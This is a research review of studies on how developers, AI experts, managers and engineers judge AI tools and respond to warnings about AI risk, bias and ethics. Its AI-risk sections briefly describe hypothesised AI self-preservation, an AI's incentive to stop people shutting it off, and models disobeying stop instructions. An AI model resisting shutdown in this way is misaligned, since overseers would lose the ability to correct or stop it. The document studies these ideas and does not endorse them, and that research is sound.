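METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. METR (2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

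The true time saving was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers found it hard to record their time when they did other work while an AI agent was running. METR therefore called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any speedup.

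So the early slowdown is a poor guide to how AI tools affect developers' speed now. The follow-up does not overturn the finding that developers in early 2025 misjudged the effect on their own tasks. But it reports no new comparison between developers' beliefs and METR's measurements, so it cannot show whether their judgement has improved.

Developers also need to judge more than their speed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes work records that Faros AI collected automatically from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per proposed code change had all grown several times faster than output. A developer may therefore be right that she works faster but not see the extra work for the colleagues who review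 her code. The records do not show how confident the developers were that their code was correct or secure, and without a randomised comparison they cannot show that AI caused the extra bugs.

METR's trials measured how well developers judge the benefit of a tool, not the safety of their own systems. A developer who overestimates how much time a tool saves her may still be cautious about releasing a medical model.

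### Whether these errors come from motive

People can evidently overestimate how much AI helps without any personal interest in the result. The METR developers may have wanted AI to help them. When METR invited one of them back, the developer was torn about returning because "I really like using AI!" But the economists and machine-learning experts were further from the truth than the developers, even though METR had offered them money for accurate forecasts. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at AI companies and perhaps had a stake in the answer, but the economists had no obvious reason to want these developers to be faster. Kaur's participants likewise approved a flawed model they had not built.

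Poor feedback could explain much of the developers' error. Each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from times that the developers themselves had reported, but it became visible only when someone compared the tasks as a group. Some developers also found working with AI less tiring, which could have made the tasks seem shorter than they were.

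Unclear measures can also produce inflated claims. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had improved their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week can truthfully report a large gain in speed, even if nobody needed the dashboard.

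Ordinary optimism also depends on how a question is worded. One study in Mohanani's review found that developers gave less optimistic estimates when asked how much effort a task required than when asked how much they could finish in a given number of hours. They presumably had the same stake in the answer in both cases.

One participant's reaction to the first METR trial shows how hard it is to identify motive from outside. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, the developer reported holding back some tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and argued that the tasks in the study were therefore unrepresentative. A commenter replied that this sounded like a search for reasons to dismiss the result. The follow-up later found that many developers were holding back tasks, so the problem was real. It is a good reason to doubt that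 the slowdown applied to all of the developers' work, but it does not explain why their forecasts were wrong, because they had made those forecasts for the same tasks that METR measured.

METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the May survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, and corrected for it. They may also have corrected too far, or AI may have helped less with their work. If METR's explanation is right, engineers can become more realistic once they learn how wrong people like them have been.

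The clinic engineer gets worse feedback than the METR developers did. If her model marks an urgent message "routine", the patient may call an ambulance or go to another clinic, and she may never hear about it. She therefore learns less than it seems from watching the model sort thousands of messages. The clinic could ask nurses to re-sort a random sample of the messages marked routine, without telling them what the model had decided. If the nurses found many urgent ones and her confidence fell accordingly, poor feedback would be enough to explain her earlier overconfidence.

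## What happened when AI researchers and managers read arguments about AI risk

Some safety information does not mention the engineer's own system. Examples include an essay arguing that advanced AI could escape human control and an opinion piece arguing that no algorithm can be free of bias. Researchers have tested such arguments on AI experts and on people with management experience. The arguments concerned the experts' field and the managers' decisions, but no participant was judging a system they had built.

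### One short text and 111 AI experts

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 answers (about 10%). Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme, ERA:AI, which also funded the survey. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

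The respondents rated nine statements on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Several concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows answers to five of the statements before the reading. The last three columns are average ratings.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
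|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

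At least a fifth of the experts must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. The views are compatible because an exaggerated danger can still deserve attention, but the overlap makes it hard to sort people into believers and deniers.

Each expert then read one of four passages, chosen at random. One, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that machines will pursue goals people do not want. Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* warned mostly about technologies other than AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* vividly described a scenario for the near future. The baseline passage was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

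When the experts rated the statements again, they expressed slightly more concern, but Field found that the shift was not statistically significant. Readers of Aschenbrenner's scenario answered much like readers of the WIRED article.

### What the missing effect can show

Only 87 of the 111 experts got past the reading, or about 22 per text, and groups that small can reveal only large effects. To compare effects across different scales, researchers divide them by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. For two equal groups, the smallest difference that a study will usually detect is roughly

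2.8 × √(2 / people per group)

standard deviations, where 2.8 reflects the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 22 people per group, that comes to 0.84. Answers in Field's survey had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the readers of one text would have had to end up a full point away from the readers of another. That is the distance from "agree" to "neutral" for the average reader.

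Field also knew each expert's earlier answers. If answers before and after the reading correlate at 0.8 (an assumption), adjusting for the earlier answers lowers the smallest detectable difference to about 0.5 standard deviations. Field could also have pooled the 65 or so readers of the three warnings and compared their answers before and after the reading. That comparison could detect an average shift of about 0.2 standard deviations, but it could not separate the effect of the text from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

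Given the survey results, a few minutes of reading probably doesn't convert many AI experts. The survey provides little evidence on whether one of these texts works moderately better than another, or than no warning at all.

### Unfamiliar or defensive

One of Field's two explanations for the experts' views is that many of them do not know the research on AI safety. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Experts more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, agreed less on average that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation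 in answers.

According to the abstract of Field's paper, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure counts those who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37% knew at least a little about it. Many of the experts were unfamiliar with the idea, but fewer than the abstract suggests.

It is also unclear whether ignorance causes the lack of concern. The few safety researchers in the sample knew the terms and worried much more than everyone else, so they could account for much of the correlation. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* similarly found that machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 were more concerned if they had thought more about advanced AI. But people who find an argument alarming are also more likely to keep thinking about it.

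Some researchers may know the arguments and worry more about something else. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 7% named the effect on jobs. Respondents could name only one main worry, so the other 97% may still have taken existential risk seriously. Scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of new technology on ignorance, an explanation that O'Donovan and colleagues consider flawed. Safety advocates should probably be just as wary of using ignorance to explain why researchers are not more afraid.

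Unfamiliarity with the arguments does not explain the experiment's result well. It could explain why experts were unconcerned before they read about the risk, but someone new to an argument should learn more from it than someone who already knows it well. The passages may have been too short to teach anyone much.

Field's other explanation is that people may be defensive and find it hard to update their beliefs. The evidence is that experts gave similar answers after reading very different texts, which Field interprets as a sign of robust worldviews. But the WIRED article contained no warning for its readers to resist. If its readers answered like the others, the warnings had little effect, and the comparison can't show whether the people who read them were defending themselves against a good argument or saw nothing new in it.

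Some of the readers' written comments suggest a more innocent explanation, which is that they found the evidence weak. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected that trends on a graph cannot predict the future. In Bayesian terms, they gave the text a likelihood ratio close to 1, because they thought an author could have written it whether or not the danger was real. They may have been wrong about that. To find out whether they were also biased, Field would have had to show them an equally speculative extrapolation with a reassuring conclusion and see whether they objected to that too.

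### Liking a text and being moved by it

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot study on which introductions to AI safety appeal most to AI researchers. Twenty-eight authors from three major machine-learning conferences rated eight essays and talks from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers. They most liked the opening posts of Jacob Steinhardt's series *More Is Different for AI* and least liked Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI. In their comments, participants often asked for empirical evidence and for realistic rather than speculative claims. They also disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

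None of the three questions measured whether readers had changed their minds. One commenter on the study noted that Steinhardt's winning series contains little about AI risk, most of it in part of the last post. An essay on an unrelated subject could have won by these measures. The result may therefore show that researchers prefer arguments about AI safety that contain little about catastrophe.

Russell's essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* appeared in both studies. It ranked fifth of eight among Gates's participants, while Field's experts liked it better than the other three texts. However, Field detected no change in its readers' beliefs. An organisation that chose training material by asking engineers which article they enjoyed could easily pick one that doesn't change their views.

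### Conversations with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Gates also interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. The 11 people whose interviews appear in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* had answered an unsolicited email and were paid. Gates put two arguments to the researchers, who said what they thought of each and why. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

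*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that Gates emailed 86 of the researchers five to six months after their interviews, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

These figures are high for a single conversation, but they are hard to interpret. Gates did not ask which way beliefs had moved, so a researcher who left with a better rebuttal could truthfully have answered yes. The researchers were also answering the person who had interviewed them. People judge changes in their own attitudes poorly, as the work on capital punishment showed. And the study had no comparison group of researchers who had spent an hour talking to Gates about something else.

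During the interviews, 24 of the 58 researchers whom Gates asked said they had changed their mind about something. Gates warns that this share (41%) is too high because of how people were selected for the question. If nobody else had changed their mind, the share among all 97 researchers would be 25%. Those who said they had changed their mind were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (correlation 0.49). Neither their earlier sympathy for the arguments nor their view of when AGI would arrive predicted a lasting effect.

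About 12 people reported doing something new at work, but none of them had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers who did consider alignment work wanted to know which projects were close to their current skills. A researcher can accept an argument that AI is dangerous without learning which projects those are, and so continue the same work.

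In the interviews, as in the conversations with conspiracy believers that Costello and colleagues studied, people could state their own objections and hear a reply, which isn't possible with a printed passage. This may be why so many of Gates's interviewees reported an effect when Field found almost none. But the two studies measured different things, since Field compared ratings before and after, while Gates asked people to look back.

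### An audience that chose to come

The audience at Harvard in March 2026 had chosen to spend an hour on AI risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes, presenting the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares reported the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

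Attendees twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if its developers proceeded largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The table groups these respondents by how much they had already heard about the arguments, leaving out one person who had heard nothing.

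| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The drop among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values unusually well because they learn from human writing.

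The Harvard audience was unusual because its median estimate was already about 50% before Soares spoke, whereas AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5% in answer to a similar question. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt that they were expected to give a higher number after the talk. Another 40 people completed only the first questionnaire. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the study overstates the average shift.

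People in Soares's audience shifted their views, and Field's experts did not. Sample size alone does not explain the difference, because almost the same number of people answered twice in each study. Familiarity does not explain it well either, because newcomers shifted most at Harvard and most of Field's experts were also new to the safety literature. Unlike the Harvard newcomers, Field's experts knew a great deal about machine learning, which may have given them firmer expectations about what AI systems can do. They also read a short passage because a survey asked them to, while the Harvard audience had given up an evening. No study has separated these explanations.

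### Managers who read about biased algorithms

Warnings about bias had a clearer effect on managers. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) reports two online experiments, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Fewer than half said they made, or might make, decisions like those in the experiments.

Participants imagined being managers who had to decide whether to adopt an algorithm. One case was about software that scores job applications at a technology company, and the other was about lending. At the end of each case, participants learned that the algorithm's results were unequal, by gender in the first experiment and by race in the second. Cowgill and colleagues took the figures from real research in which the existing process was even more unequal, but they showed this comparison to only a random third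 of participants. Another third could click to see it, and the rest were told nothing about the existing process.

In the first experiment, some participants read an opinion article before judging their second case. The "fatalistic" article, from *Fortune*, said that nobody can fully rid AI of bias. The "counterfactual" article, from *Harvard Business Review*, argued that a biased algorithm may still be better than the more biased people it would replace. The table gives each article's effect, in standard deviations, compared with reading neither.

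| Managers' judgement | Counterfactual article | Fatalistic article | Gap between the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology's impact is positive | +0.24 | −0.16 | 0.40 |
| The company should adopt it | +0.19 | −0.28 | 0.47 |
| Lawsuits or bad publicity are likely | −0.12 | +0.19 | 0.31 |
| Such problems would be damaging | −0.14 | +0.06 | 0.20 |

Only two of the effects in the middle columns are significant at the 5% level. The counterfactual article made managers more positive about the technology's impact, and the fatalistic article made them less willing to adopt it. The differences between the two articles' effects are more reliable. All are significant at the 5% level except the last, which narrowly misses it.

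A drop of 0.28 standard deviations is modest. It would move a manager from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile in willingness to adopt the algorithm. Field would have needed roughly 200 readers per text to detect a difference of about this size between two texts, so the study could have missed a similar effect among the AI experts.

Cowgill and colleagues then asked participants to imagine that engineers had spent six months trying to fix the imbalance. This raised willingness to adopt by 0.27, but the increase was no larger among people who had read the fatalistic article, so the gap between them and the other participants remained.

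### How a true warning can lead to a worse decision

Cowgill and colleagues conclude that fatalistic arguments lead managers to abandon AI even when it reduces disparities. Suppose the clinic's model misses 2% of urgent messages from native English speakers and 4% of those from non-native speakers, while the nurses miss 4% and 8%. A manager who learns only that the model's miss rate is twice as high for non-native speakers has accurate information, but may still scrap the model and go back to the nurses. The clinic would then miss twice as many urgent messages from non-native speakers.

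The manager in this example acted promptly on the safety information, and her patients are worse off. How readily someone acts on a warning is therefore not enough to show whether their judgement is good or biased.

The manager lacked a comparison with the existing process. In the first experiment, participants who always saw figures for that process were 0.65 standard deviations more willing to adopt the algorithm than those who were told nothing about the existing process. This effect was more than twice that of the fatalistic article. Many participants who rejected the fairer option therefore did not know it was fairer, so their choices do not show that they cared little about disparities.

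The fatalistic article may also have made people less interested in the comparison. Some of Cowgill's analyses suggest that its readers were less likely to look at the existing process or take it into account. This evidence is weaker because the method assumes that the articles changed decisions only by changing who looked at the existing process, when they could also have changed decisions directly.

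Another possible explanation is fear of lawsuits. Cowgill and colleagues point out that outsiders find human judgement harder to audit than an algorithm. A company that returns to human decisions may therefore reduce its legal risk without treating anyone more fairly. A manager who wanted to avoid blame might choose that option even after seeing the comparison.

### Whether mathematics makes a warning more convincing

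In the second experiment, participants read an expert's report for or against the algorithm. Half of the reports came from a sociologist and were in plain prose. The others came from a physicist, looked like scientific papers and repeated the same points in mathematical notation. Cowgill and colleagues call these features "scientific veneer".

The content of the report mattered far more than its appearance. When the reports were written in plain prose, participants who read a favourable one were 1.1 standard deviations more willing to adopt the algorithm than those who read a critical one. This gap is more than twice the one between readers of the two opinion articles, possibly because the reports assessed the system in question while the articles discussed algorithms in general. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this explanation is tentative, but it fits the finding that specific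 evidence persuades conspiracy believers.

The veneer lowered yes-or-no recommendations by 0.21 when the report was critical. When the report was favourable, it raised them by about 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cowgill and colleagues give the increase for favourable reports as 0.27, but their results show that 0.27 is the difference between the veneer's effects on the two kinds of report. When participants gave their recommendation on a finer scale, the veneer had no detectable effect for either kind. There is some evidence that equations make a critical report more persuasive, but hardly any that they do the same for a favourable one.

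These participants gave advice about imaginary companies and had nothing to lose if the advice was bad. Cowgill has also tested reminders about bias on programmers, who had to build something. A manager who has already spent a year's budget on an algorithm might be much less receptive to the fatalistic article.

### The charge of motivated reasoning

People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI and people who doubt it can each accuse the other of believing what suits them. Field compares doubts about AI safety with scepticism about climate science, and took a classification of objections from Roman Yampolskiy's paper *AI Risk Denialism*. Kestin and Soares suggest that AI researchers' career choices may bias their estimates of the danger downwards. On the other side, O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who has a political or financial stake in the technology they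 are assessing. They also object that the 2023 survey of AI researchers came from an organisation that focuses on existential risk.

Both sides have stakes. An engineer at an AI company may lose income and standing if the public decides that her work is dangerous. A safety researcher may lose funding if the public decides that it isn't, and Soares had a book to promote. But these stakes show only that motivated reasoning is possible, and the effect of career choice that Kestin and Soares describe would not require it. If people who fear AI tend to avoid jobs building it, those who take the jobs will be less worried on average, even if they all weigh the evidence fairly.

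The reasons the two sides give may also be their real reasons for disagreeing. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and optimist, and Yampolskiy, who considers controlling superintelligence an effectively unsolvable problem, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. They disagree about how fast capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

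This makes the disagreement look less like a clash of values, but it does not rule out motivated reasoning on either side. When nobody can check a forecast for a decade, people can easily build a reasonable-looking case for the one they prefer. Koçak and colleagues studied only what people said in public and make no claim about why they said it. In an earlier project, experts from opposing sides spent months in structured exchanges and barely converged. Bias on both sides would explain this, but so would both sides honestly waiting for evidence that does not yet exist.

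### How to test the charge

A fair test would need to be able to detect bias in both engineers at AI companies and safety researchers. Thaler's test, which measures whether people trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, could do this. Participants would estimate something checkable, such as the share of trials in which a new model disobeys an instruction to stop, and then receive a message saying that the true share is higher or lower than their estimate. Someone who wants AI to be safe would put more trust in the message if it said "lower", while someone who wants to be proved right about the danger would trust it more if it said "higher".

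Testing whether arguments change minds would also require a comparison group like Costello's, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Costello and colleagues also varied whether people rated a belief before or after explaining it, since explaining a belief can by itself expose gaps in it. The readers of Field's WIRED article were a comparison group, but there were far too few of them, since detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between the effects of two texts would take about 250 readers for each.

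Engineers' personal stake in a system is the hardest thing to vary, because researchers can't assign people to careers at random. But researchers could give engineers at two competing companies the same report of a failed safety test, changing only which company's model had failed. They would first have to ask the engineers how likely they thought each model was to fail. If engineers at both companies found more fault with the test when their own model failed it, by more than those expectations could justify, their loyalties would be the most likely explanation. The researchers could then check a few months later whether anyone had changed how they test their systems.

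## What training, reminders and technical guidance changed in engineers' work

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write an algorithm that predicts people's mathematics scores from the kind of details found on a job application. Some of the engineers worked with skewed data, and some of those also received a warning that it might be biased. The researchers could check the engineers' algorithms for the effects of the warning, whereas Cowgill's managers had only said what an imaginary company should do.

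### One job under four conditions

About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. Over half of them had already graduated, and 31% had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The other engineers were freelancers hired online, with almost four years' experience on average. The published counts do not quite agree, since the 60 freelancers would be 15% of 400 engineers, not the stated 20%. The total of about 400 does fit the 8.2 million predictions the engineers made about 20,000 people, which would require 410 engineers if each made one prediction per person.

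The data came from an international test of adults' skills run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Each engineer received examples of people's details and scores to train the algorithm to predict other people's scores. The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups.

| Group | Examples to learn from | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
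| Reminder | Skewed | A non-technical reminder that bias was possible |
| Guidance | Skewed | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting skewed data |

*Biased Programmers?*, a registered plan with the same main title (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), describes the skewed data as a sample of people who conform to stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. For example, if half of all women had technical jobs and averaged 300 points on the test, and the other half averaged 220, the true average for women would be 260. A sample of 30 women with technical jobs and 90 without would average only 240. A simple algorithm that predicted the sample average for every woman would be 20 points too low overall.

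The researchers scored the algorithms on a representative group of people, so an engineer who corrected for the missing women could expect to do better. Under the plan, accurate predictions earned the students higher grades and the freelancers prizes and bonuses. Within each of the four groups, the researchers also randomly gave each student one of two pass marks and one of two amounts of extra credit for beating it.

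Finally, the researchers tested the algorithms on pairs of applicants who were identical except for their gender. If an algorithm predicts 262 for a man and 250 for a woman with the same details, gender alone accounts for the 12-point gap. An engineer could pass this audit by deleting the gender column, but the algorithm might still underestimate people in jobs that mostly women do. Comparing its predictions with people's real scores would reveal that error.

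### Why a more accurate algorithm can be just as biased

Predictions can be wrong in two ways. Bias, in the statistical sense, is how far they are too high or too low on average. Variance is how widely they scatter around their own average. The usual measure of accuracy, the mean squared error, combines the two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a woman's true score is 260, and four engineers' algorithms each predict it. The table shows three invented sets of predictions.

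| | Predictions | Average | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 210, 230, 250, 270 | 240 | −20 | 500 | 900 |
| Variance reduced | 230, 240, 240, 250 | 240 | −20 | 50 | 450 |
| Bias removed | 230, 250, 270, 290 | 260 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Reducing the variance halves the error, which is slightly more than removing the bias does, but it may leave the woman worse off. If an employer interviews only people with a predicted score of at least 255, one of the four original algorithms would get her an interview. Reducing the variance lowers that number to zero, while removing the bias raises it to two. An engineer who looks only at accuracy could therefore believe they have dealt with a warning about bias when they have made its consequences worse.

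### What changed the algorithms

Better data did the most to reduce bias. About a third of its benefit came from the engineers, who worked longer hours and responded more to the incentives when their data was better. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that engineers have more reason to work an extra hour when good data lets them achieve more in it. The experiment's four-page summary gives no effect sizes, so it does not show how much the groups' results differed.

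The reminder made algorithms more accurate, mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. This may be because it made engineers check their work more carefully with methods they already knew. One standard method is cross-validation, in which an engineer trains the algorithm on some of the examples and tests it on the rest. This shows when an algorithm has learned quirks of a few examples, a common cause of high variance, but it cannot detect a skew that runs through the whole dataset. In the example above, the women used for testing would also average about 240, so an algorithm that predicted 240 for them would seem to work well.

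Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the resulting algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had written in their plan that programmers might not understand the new techniques, or might ignore or misapply them.

The guidance group had also received the reminder, so engineers who did not read the technical paper should have done as well as those who got only the reminder. Ignoring the guidance therefore would not by itself explain the poor result. The paper may have done some harm, perhaps by taking up time or by leading people to attempt corrections they could not carry out. Alternatively, if the comparison is between only the engineers who failed to follow the guidance and the whole reminder group, those engineers may have done worse because they were weaker programmers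 to begin with.

Corrections of this kind are harder to apply than to describe. In the example, the engineer could count each woman with a technical job three times, so that these 30 women count as much as the 90 without technical jobs. This would raise the average to the correct 260. But she has to know or estimate that half of all women have technical jobs, when only a quarter of the women in her data do. Each of the 30 women would also have three times as much influence on the result, so a few unusual ones could distort it. A correction that removes bias can therefore add variance, and a careless one may add variance without removing the bias.

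The engineers' own backgrounds and attitudes seemed to matter little. The researchers gave them an implicit bias test, which measures how readily people associate men with careers. They found no evidence that engineers with low scores, female engineers or minority engineers wrote less biased algorithms. However, about 29% of the 400 engineers were women, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between men and women of less than about 0.3 standard deviations.

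Gender did affect which mistakes the engineers made. Two men's errors were more likely to resemble each other than a man's and a woman's were. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions therefore improved accuracy more than averaging two men's, because errors cancel out only when they differ. If each algorithm's errors have a variance of 500, averaging two algorithms lowers it to 400 when their errors correlate at 0.6 and to 300 when they correlate at 0.2. But averaging would not remove a bias that both algorithms learned from the same skewed sample.

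For the clinic, these results suggest that it is worth telling the engineer her training messages may be unrepresentative, because this takes almost no effort, but that it probably won't fix the problem. Collecting the missing messages would help more, and would help whether or not she believed the warning.

### Reading a code of ethics

Many employers and professional bodies rely on a more general reminder, the code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, updated its code in 2018 and says it is meant as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects such decisions with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers who had at least five years' experience.

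The participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and gave them a short version of it with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most based on questions developers had posted online. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

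The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. Excluding the two students who neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the background page did not change this result. Two of the dilemmas were based on real scandals: Volkswagen's "Dieselgate", in which cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test, and the case of an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo who took its code home. The table gives the share of participants who chose the questionable action, calculated from the published counts.

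| Action | Students with code | Students without | Professionals with code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | 17% | 21% | 43% | 38% |
| Copy company data to a personal drive | 0% | 3% | 10% | 11% |

About 40% of the professionals said they would write the test-evading software, although 100 of the 105 said that ethical behaviour is probably or definitely important to success in an organisation. Agreeing that ethics matters evidently did not help many of them decide what to do in a particular case.

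The study is too small to show that the code has no effect. On a question that splits people evenly, it could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 27 percentage points between the two groups of professionals, and about 35 points between the two groups of students. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the options, compared with 50% of the others, and even that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is also narrow, because the control group had just read that their new employer had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore measured what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code, while others found no effect.

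A particular story may be more useful than a list of principles. None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate when asked about news stories said they would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The comparison was not randomised, and students who follow news about corporate scandals may care more about ethics anyway. Those who recognised the story may also have guessed which answer the researchers would approve of. Still, the result gives some reason to try stories of harm with developers, as Nahar and colleagues later did.

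### What ethics courses change

A course gives people much more time to absorb an idea than a reminder does, but few evaluations follow students into their jobs. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches, most ethics courses measure their success by students' self-reported satisfaction and awareness of ethical problems. In one evaluation it describes, 85% of students agreed that a guest lecture on ethics had made them more interested in the moral issues it covered. In another, first-year students rated their interest in ethics and ability to deal with ethical issues more highly after an ethics module in a technical course.

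These gains are in the attitudes students reported. People can feel better informed without knowing more, so the gains don't show that the students learned anything, and they are even weaker evidence of what the students will do at work. *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (2025) reports how 12 students rated a course that taught the mathematics of machine learning through problems in healthcare. The students said whether the mathematics had helped them understand the ethics and whether they felt better prepared for public debates about AI. Their answers may help a teacher improve the course, but a student who felt prepared might still overlook a skewed sample.

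Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States and compared those who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism with those who hadn't. They had tested the survey questions for reliability, and they adjusted the comparison for age, gender, ethnicity and student status. The figures in the table work roughly like correlations, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

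| Attitude | One of the statements that measured it | Association with having taken a course |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own ability | I could voice my views on ethical issues effectively in a joint project | 0.30 |
| Belief that workplaces respond | Workplaces address ethical concerns when employees raise them | 0.27 |
| Techno-solutionism | The right techniques can always correct biases in a dataset | 0.17 |
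| Valuing ethics training | Every software engineer's training should cover the social impacts of software | 0.11 |
| Valuing marginalised groups' views | Public software requires input from marginalised groups | 0.08 (not significant) |

People who had taken a course were more confident that they could deal with ethical problems and more inclined to think that technology can solve them. Padiyath and colleagues suggest that courses may be teaching students to treat ethical questions as technical puzzles. Their measure of techno-solutionism also included the statement that a large enough dataset can overcome any bias in how people collected it. This is false in the example of the women's scores, because ten times as much data with the same skew would still average 240. An engineer who believed the statement would see little point in checking who was missing from the data.

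The courses may not have caused any of these differences. People who already care about ethics may be more likely to choose such a course, and people who are optimistic about technology may choose degrees that include one. The survey also combined every kind of course, so a good one could have quite different effects from the average.

The survey contains some evidence about conduct, also self-reported. Padiyath and colleagues asked people with industry experience whether they had noticed an ethical problem at work and, if so, whether they had acted on it, such as by discussing it with colleagues or refusing to work on the project. Those who had acted were more confident in their own ability (0.16 on the same scale) and in their workplace's willingness to respond (0.21). Confidence may have led them to act, or acting and getting a good response may have made them more confident.

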